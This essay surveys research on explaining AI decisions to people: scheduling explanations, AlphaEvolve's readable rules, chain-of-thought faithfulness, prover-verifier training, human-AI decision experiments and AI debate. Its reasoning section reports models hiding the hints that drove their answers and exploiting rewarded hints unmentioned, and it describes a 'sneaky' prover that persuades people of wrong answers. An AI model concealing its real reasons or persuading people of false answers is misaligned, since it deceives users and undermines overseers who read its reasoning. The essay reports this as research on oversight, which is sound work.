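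Finding the conflict can take more or less time than finding the schedule. Khan's solver took 6 milliseconds to find the schedule and 440 to produce the seven explanations. In a larger simulation with 200 requests, the schedule took less than a quarter of a second, but the explanations took 14 minutes altogether. For project schedules that were harder to solve, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that finding a conflict was faster, with a median of 3.3 seconds compared with 31.2 seconds for solving.

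A contrastive explanation only covers the alternative that the user thought of. (Some solvers can also put a limit on how much better any other plan could be, though without giving a reason.) Contrastive explanations work much better for schedules than for Go. If Redmond had asked why AlphaGo didn't play P7, the program could have compared its estimated chances of winning after P7 and P10. But no constraint ruled out P7, and the estimates came from a network that nobody can follow, so he would have learned how much lower the estimate for P7 was, but not why.

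### Programs that people can read

Developers can have an AI system write something readable and use that instead of explaining an opaque system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a computer program, automatic tests score each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. The language models remain opaque, but nobody has to understand them to run the program they wrote.

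Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centres assign computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, and those processors then go to waste. The scheduling software, Borg, first identifies the machines that could run a job and then picks the one with the highest score. AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing scoring rule and found this one:

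score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, so the score is −3. On a machine with 8 processors and 10 gigabytes free, c is 0.25 and m is 0.8, so the score is about −4.6. Borg would therefore choose the first machine. On the second, the job would have left six processors and only 2 gigabytes of memory free, so most of those processors might have stayed idle.

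An engineer can see how the rule works. The sum of m/c and c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. The other two terms favour machines with more room. She can also predict what the rule will do with an unusual job, and change the rule if she doesn't like the result.

Google DeepMind reports that the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Google's engineers chose it over a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning to make the assignments. The readable rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. According to Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, engineers prefer readable code even when it performs slightly worse. The data-centre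 case doesn't test this, because Google's engineers didn't have to give up any performance.

Neural schedulers are hard to adjust, which helps explain the preference. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) observes that simple rules of thumb still beat a neural scheduler in some cases, and that engineers have no easy way to adjust the network for those cases. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) proposes a compromise, which is to train a neural scheduler, record what it does in many situations and fit a decision tree to the records. Engineers who then run the tree know exactly what rule they are using, but if they keep running the network and use the tree only to explain it, the explanation will be wrong wherever the two disagree.

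People can read a program and see what it does without learning why it works so well. Reading AlphaEvolve's formula doesn't tell them why the four terms should count equally, or why this formula should beat another that also favours balanced machines. Google's engineers learned that it worked by testing it in a simulator on recent workloads and then measuring the results in the company's data centres. Readable designs can be surprising, too. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes chief scientist Jeff Dean as saying that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips.

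Other companies now use AlphaEvolve too. According to the same announcement, the French company FM Logistic used it to improve its routing by 10.4 percent over an already heavily optimised solution. Beyer (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, reports that AlphaEvolve became available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026.

### Reasoning written out by language models

Language models often write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads to the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The text reads like an explanation, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

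*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two experiments from 2023 that raised doubts about whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that models could base an answer on a superficial cue in the question and then write reasoning that rationalised it. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and the models could still reach the right answer, so in those cases the answer can't have depended much on the text.

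In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint. One was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access to a computer system. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Chen and colleagues also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

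Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 20 and 29 percent. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. The models were also less faithful on harder questions, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a superhuman system by reading its chains of thought.

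Training the model to get more answers right made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder set. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six versions it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

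Models also give unfaithful explanations outside artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time.

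Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are now old models, and research from 2026 suggests that faithfulness depends on the model and on whether one reads its internal reasoning or its output. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that some model families are much easier to monitor than others. It also cites a study in which a model's internal reasoning seemed more faithful than the output users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in open-weight models, whose internal text anyone can read. Users who see only the final answer may therefore be reading the less faithful text.

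Chains of thought can be useful even when they score low on these tests. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that the texts may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps. A chain of thought is therefore probably a better record of the calculation than of everything that influenced the model. A user who can check the steps, as with a proof, can also rely on them without knowing whether they caused the answer.

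### Choosing a worse plan because people expect it

Sarkar (2022) points out in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that scientists and programmers have to develop explanations, and that computers use time and energy to produce them. He also argues that explanations must leave out more as models grow, because people can absorb only so much information. Explanations may be worth these drawbacks for a medical diagnosis, but probably not for every suggestion in a search box.

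A less obvious cost arises when a system changes its plan so that it needs less explaining. Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan "explicable" if it fits what the user expects, and propose that a planner minimise this total:

α × (cost of the plan) + β × (cost of the explanation) + γ × (inexplicability)

Inexplicability measures how odd the plan still looks to the user after the explanation. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts.

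In the van example, inexplicability could be how many minutes slower the chosen route looks to the dispatcher than his own best route. The table compares three options with γ set to 3 and the other weights set to 1, counting the effort of explaining a fact as equal to either 2 or 10 minutes of driving.

| Route and explanation | Actual driving time | Looks slower by | Total if a fact costs 2 | Total if a fact costs 10 |
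|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road; bridge closure and roadworks explained | 35 | 0 | 39 | 55 |
| Ring road; nothing explained | 35 | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Town centre; only bridge closure explained | 43 | 0 | 45 | 53 |

When the penalty for explaining is small, the planner takes the ring road and gives both reasons. When the penalty is 10 for each fact, it sends the van through the town centre, which takes eight minutes longer but needs only one reason. This plan looks sensible to the dispatcher only because nobody has told him about the roadworks. He thinks the town centre route takes 28 minutes, but it will take 43.

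Sreedharan and colleagues give a similar example with a rescue robot. If explanations are burdensome enough, the robot clears a passage full of rubble, even though this isn't the best plan in either its own model or its supervisor's. This could still be sensible in an emergency, when a confused supervisor might stop the robot and nobody has time to talk.

The loss can be much greater for a superhuman system, because its most valuable decisions may be the ones people don't expect. A Go program that penalized inexplicable moves heavily enough would have played P7 instead of P10. This would have had the same effect as an override, but nobody would have decided to overrule the program, and its record would not show what was lost. If developers use this method, they should at least measure how much worse the expected plans are.

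### Paying for answers that people can check

Training a language model to write clearly can make it less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model to solve school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time to check these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

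Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier that learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, while a "sneaky" one earned them for wrong solutions that did. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that were easier to check. People also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training.

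The resulting model kept only about half of the accuracy gain that came from training for correct answers alone, a loss sometimes called a legibility tax. The same training also produced a sneaky prover whose mistakes people became worse at catching, so persuasive, readable text is not necessarily right.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it used school maths and models that are long out of date. Developers soon found another way to handle the trade-off. In September 2024, two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which wrote long chains of thought, and showed users only a summary of them. The summary can be readable without restricting how the model reasons, but it only describes a chain of thought, which may itself misrepresent how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek still trained R1 to make its reasoning somewhat more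 readable by rewarding it for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

Kirchner and colleagues lost that half with one training method on one kind of problem, using a model that had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text. The loss from making a model's answers legible is therefore not fixed, and a better method might reduce it. But the result does show that developers can't assume explanations will become clear by themselves as models get better at finding answers.

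### Does a system have to be opaque to be accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people often accept this trade-off too readily. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. She would rather have developers build a model that people can understand from the start.

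Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula, to do this. Rudin and her colleagues found a model that was about as accurate on data from Florida, using three short rules about a person's age, sex and number of previous offences. She makes the same argument about models that are too complicated to follow, even if they aren't secret. She expects such results more generally because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and when they do, at least one is likely to be simple. A simple model may even be more accurate, because people can spot and correct mistakes in the data or the model.

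Rudin's argument is strongest when each item in the data already means something to a person, such as age or the number of previous offences, and when no model can predict very well. Whether someone is arrested again, for example, depends on many things that aren't in the data, so a complicated model has little extra information to use, and a simple one can predict about as well.

Go is different in both respects. A stone at Q11 means little without the rest of the board, and neither player has hidden information. A program can keep getting better at evaluating positions or looking ahead long after it has passed the best human players. In chess, Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, used to evaluate positions with a formula its programmers had written and could read. They added a neural network in 2020 because it made the program much stronger, and by 2023 they had removed the old formula.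 People may still be able to learn some of what such networks contain. Researchers have extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters, but nobody has turned a whole network into a short set of rules that plays equally well.

Planning raises a different problem, because the model is often readable already. A dispatcher can check every distance, deadline and lorry size that a route planner uses, but he can't follow its search through an enormous number of possible plans. Replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one doesn't shorten this search. A simple rule that he could follow, such as always driving to the nearest remaining customer, will often produce a longer route.

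AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is simpler than a neural network and worked better, which shows that Rudin can still be right about some planning tasks. Google had good reason to look for such a rule and plenty of engineers who could have written it, but it took an AI system to find it. The lack of a good readable solution may sometimes just mean that nobody has searched hard enough, and AI systems that write and test programs make that search easier. Before developers accept an opaque planner, they could run such a search and measure how much worse the best readable program performs.

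## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Explanations take time and can make a system's results worse, so they should benefit users in some way. The obvious benefit would be better decisions, with users accepting more of the system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. By 2020, several experiments seemed to show this benefit, because people who got advice and explanations from an AI did better than people working alone.

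Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with explained advice, but the AI was right 87 percent of the time. In another, people guessing house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with explained advice, while the AI was off by $200,000. The explanations may only have persuaded people to follow a system that was better than they were, and people would have done better by copying all of its answers.

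Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it wouldn't be the best strategy. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by a person.

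In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI help were more accurate than both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks, but explanations never improved their accuracy significantly. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People with AI help were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of its answer. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining a second possible answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference either.

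The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 percent on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious enough to notice despite the explanation. A superhuman system would make fewer mistakes of this kind.

Even people who work with AI professionally may be misled by unhelpful explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which eleven AI professionals at Microsoft examined a model using popular charting tools. The charts sometimes helped them find missing data, but they often misread the charts and trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered them to make no sense. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion.

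### Separating the answer from the explanation

People who get an explanation from an AI usually get its answer too, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated their effects by showing them one at a time. In the study, 27 students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing. They first answered on their own, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a short text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most affected a neural network's choice.

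| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but not more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy, and it didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and a student had disagreed with it, the student gave the right answer about a third of the time, both before and after seeing the explanation. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

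Cohen and colleagues then gave ten puzzles each to 100 other students, divided into five groups of 20. One group had no help, and one saw only an AI's answers, which were right on six of the ten puzzles. The other three groups saw the same answers with a heat map, a written explanation, or the AI's probability for each possible answer. Students with no help got 24.6 percent right, and those who saw only the AI's answers got 53.5 percent. The students who also saw a heat map got 55.0 percent, those who saw a written explanation got 57.0 percent, and those who saw the probabilities got 60.5 percent.

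In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues claimed that showing probabilities worked significantly better than showing explanations, but they have since withdrawn that claim because the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment does show that the AI's answer helped students a lot. The AI was right 60 percent of the time, so students who saw an explanation would on average have done slightly better by copying its answer.

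The third experiment had very different results. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers again chose questions so that the AI was right on six. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5 percent right. Those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0 percent, those given explanations by human experts got 55.5 percent, and those given ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5 percent, well above the AI's own 60 percent. Compared with students who saw only the answers, those given ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

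Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems, but that students solving visual puzzles have to translate the words back into shapes. The experiments also used different models and different explanations, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The difference in the models' instructions looks important to me. Claude had to explain the answer it chose for each puzzle, while ChatGPT-5 had to write a sentence or two about every LSAT answer, including the ones it rejected. A student who doubted ChatGPT-5's choice could therefore compare it with the others.

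The 72.5 percent result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each group had only 20 students, and Bansal and colleagues, with about 100 people per group, found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues even took their expert explanations from that earlier study. However, Bansal and colleagues used an answer plus a confidence score as the baseline, and they didn't test explanations written by a language model.

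### Persuasive explanations

Language models can make a case for almost any answer, so a better-written explanation isn't necessarily more useful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Some also saw an explanation, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

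None of the explanations changed people's accuracy significantly, but people followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people's decisions and didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. When Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately, they found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong ones. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits what Bansal and colleagues found.

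The explanations in this experiment added little useful information. GPT-4o argued from facts that people could already see in the table, such as a student's absences and weekly study hours, and those facts aren't enough to determine whether she will pass.

The kind of help a system gives may also affect how alert its users are later. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. An experiment that measures only the first few decisions could therefore make direct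 answers look better than they are. But instructions can replace direct answers only if the user can carry them out, and no dispatcher could follow instructions to plan 200 deliveries in his head as well as a route planner does.

### When does a user improve on the system?

Whether a user makes a system's results better or worse depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *p* the share of those right answers that the user accepts, and *r* the user's error recovery, which is the share of wrong answers that the user rejects and replaces with the right one. If each question has one right answer, the accuracy of the user and the system together is:

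a × p + (1 − a) × r

For the LSAT students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, *a* was 0.6, *p* was 0.892 and *r* was 0.475. This gives 0.535 + 0.190, or about 72.5 percent, which matches the measured result.

The user improves on the system only by fixing more wrong answers than he spoils right ones. In symbols, (1 − a) × r has to be greater than a × (1 − p), which rearranges to:

a < r / (r + 1 − p)

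With the LSAT figures, the limit is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.108), or about 81 percent. If the system is right more often than that and the students behave the same way, the students will make its results worse. The table gives the limits for the groups in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

| Task and what students saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (p) | Recovered from wrong answers (r) | Limit on the AI's accuracy |
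|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 51% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 61% |
| LSAT, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 42% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 44% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 53% |
| LSAT, ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 81% |

Even the best of these groups would be a poor check on a very accurate system. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, students who behaved like the last group would be right only 87 percent of the time. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time and the students still corrected 47.5 percent of its mistakes, they would have to reject fewer than one in 200 of its right answers to match its accuracy.

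These limits are only rough guides, because Cohen and colleagues measured *p* and *r* with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Both could change as the AI improves. People may accept more of its right answers after seeing it do well, which would raise *p*. But they may also stop looking for mistakes, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower *r*. *AI and ethics could finance become too reliant on AI*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes an experiment by the researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. He warns that people with a very good AI may end up "falling asleep at the wheel". Accepting every answer doesn't make the system less accurate, but it means the user isn't checking the AI's work.

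The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures, and average losses could likewise hide rare but valuable rescues. Suppose fixing one of the AI's mistakes does ten times as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm. The limit for the LSAT figures then rises from 81 percent to about 98 percent. A hospital might therefore keep a doctor who lowers a system's average accuracy if she reliably catches the mistakes that would kill someone.

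One way to keep the benefit of human judgement is to ask for it only when the system is unsure. Cohen and colleagues applied this rule to the puzzle experiment, using the answers of students who had seen the AI's probabilities. They kept the AI's answer when its probability was more than ten percentage points above that of the next-best answer, and used the student's answer in all other cases. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, better than any group of students achieved on the puzzles, though the rule was not tested in a separate experiment. It also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the same rule would have let those mistakes through.

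Few of these experiments used a system stronger than every expert. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was no better than ordinary people, and Cohen and colleagues chose questions that their AI got wrong 40 percent of the time. One of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues discuss used a quiz program that outperformed top trivia players, but it didn't report the program's exact accuracy on the questions people answered. The puzzle experiment is closer to the superhuman case in that the AI was far better than the unaided students. Those students had little chance of replacing a wrong answer with the right one, even if they noticed that an answer seemed wrong.

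A superhuman system doesn't have to be right 99 percent of the time, though. If the best people get half of a set of very hard questions right, a system that gets 60 percent right could be superhuman and still leave many mistakes to fix. The result of the formula depends on whether users can find those mistakes.

### Checking has to be easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the user check the answer. Fok and Weld, who both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, give the example of a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to find out whether this is true. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it goes through a wall, which takes far less effort than finding the path.

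Most explanations in experiments don't show that the AI's answer is right. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may have changed her mind in the last sentence. An AI can also give a silly reason for a right answer. A user who rejects the answer because of the silly reason makes a mistake, and one who only becomes suspicious still has to solve the problem himself.

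Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without the explanation. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, so the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis than as a settled rule.

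*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by giving mazes to 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80 percent of the time, about as often as people did alone. Some people saw only the exit the AI chose, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

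In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The path saves a lot of effort in a large maze but little in a small one, because solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a path through it.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", contained the same information as the highlighted path but did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after passing through a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly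 a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what a right answer is worth to them.

This is encouraging for superhuman systems, because their tasks are hard to solve and an easy check would save the user a lot of work. But checking was unusually reliable in the maze experiment, because every wrong answer came with a visible fault in the path. Real explanations don't always reveal the mistake. The drawn path also shows only that an exit can be reached. Fok points out that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them wouldn't answer it, and people would need to see the shortest path to each.

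Users of a superhuman planner can usually check whether a plan is valid, but not whether it is the best one. A dispatcher, for example, can quickly check that a delivery plan visits every customer, keeps to the time windows and doesn't overload a lorry. An explanation that makes these checks easier could help him catch serious faults, such as a delivery to a closed warehouse, but it gives him no good reason to replace a valid plan just because it looks odd.

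Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their highlighted path through a maze to a chess program showing the moves it expects to follow. But a line of moves is harder to verify than a maze path, which a person can check by seeing whether it crosses a wall. If AlphaGo had shown Redmond the continuation it expected after P10, he could have checked that every move was legal. To know that P10 was good, he would also have needed to know that Lee had no better replies and that the final position favoured Black.

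For a single decision, Fok considers checkability more important than faithfulness. A reader can check a proof, for instance, no matter how its author found it. In the formula, a perfect check raises *p* to 1, because the user never rejects a right answer. The user can then do better than the system, however accurate it is, as long as he can fix some of its mistakes. Fok gives the example of an image classifier that is right only 10 percent of the time, which would make it useless without the check. Someone who gets 80 percent right alone, and can always tell when the classifier is right, reaches 82 percent with its help.

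When users can't check a system's answers, Fok recommends judging their reliance by what they could have known at the time. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time and a system is right 99.999 percent of the time. Someone who follows the system when it is wrong is over-relying on it by the usual definition, but following it was still the sensible choice. On this view, a user who can't check a superhuman system's answers should mostly follow them, and an explanation he can't use to check them gives him little reason to do otherwise.

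### Letting models argue with each other

If a user can't check an answer alone, another AI system could help by arguing against it. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a judge who couldn't read the story chose between them. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

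These debaters knew more than the judges because they had read the story, not because they were better at reasoning. This matters for superhuman systems, whose users often have all the facts already. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debates on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate helped most clearly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on other tasks, such as mathematics, were mixed. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI advisers had argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single adviser.

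A single model can also generate arguments for both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants were recruited from people who had finished high school, so that most could follow an argument about physics, chemistry or mathematics but couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people.

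| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

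The group that saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people more trusting whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, so they were also better at telling the two apart. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

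People's opinions of the explanations were again unreliable. They rated 83 percent of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5 percent of the chains of thought. Yet another model, DeepSeek's V3, had written the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they didn't describe how R1 had reached its answer. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

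In Go, two programs could argue over whether P10 or P7 was the better move by playing out the continuations, each choosing the replies that most weakened the other's case. A judge would then have to follow only a few lines of play instead of AlphaGo's whole search. But he would still have to decide who was ahead at the end of each line, and if the programs stopped before the position was clear to him, he would again have to trust a value network that he couldn't follow.

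## When do people make a stronger system's results worse?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons in total.

On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. (Standard deviations put tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices on one scale.) The result depended heavily on which was stronger. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

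Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the reversal. They used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for both tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were better than the AI at identifying birds could apparently tell when to ignore it. People judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance on their own, and their involvement made the results four percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it, although they didn't test this. If they are right, a superhuman system is the worst case for having the AI advise and a person make the final decision, which is how more than 95 percent of the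 systems in the analysis worked.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI did together, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. The type of task mattered more. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the task was to choose between fixed options. It seemed to improve performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

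The results varied widely between experiments, and a "stronger" AI was often stronger only than the students or online workers who took part. So the analysis doesn't measure superhuman systems directly, but it covers many cases in which the user was clearly weaker than the AI, as every user of a superhuman system is.

The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked small samples. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from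 only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the papers didn't measure the AI alone.

In the new analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But the explanations may only have persuaded people to copy a stronger AI, as Bansal and colleagues warned.

### Explanations with feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first analysis was too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical participant did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a version in which people were told the right answer after each task.

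Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74 papers to test whether seeing the right answers matters. When people saw explanations but not the right answers, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people saw both, the pair did better by 0.30, though plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. In experiments without explanations, seeing the right answers made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones to trust.

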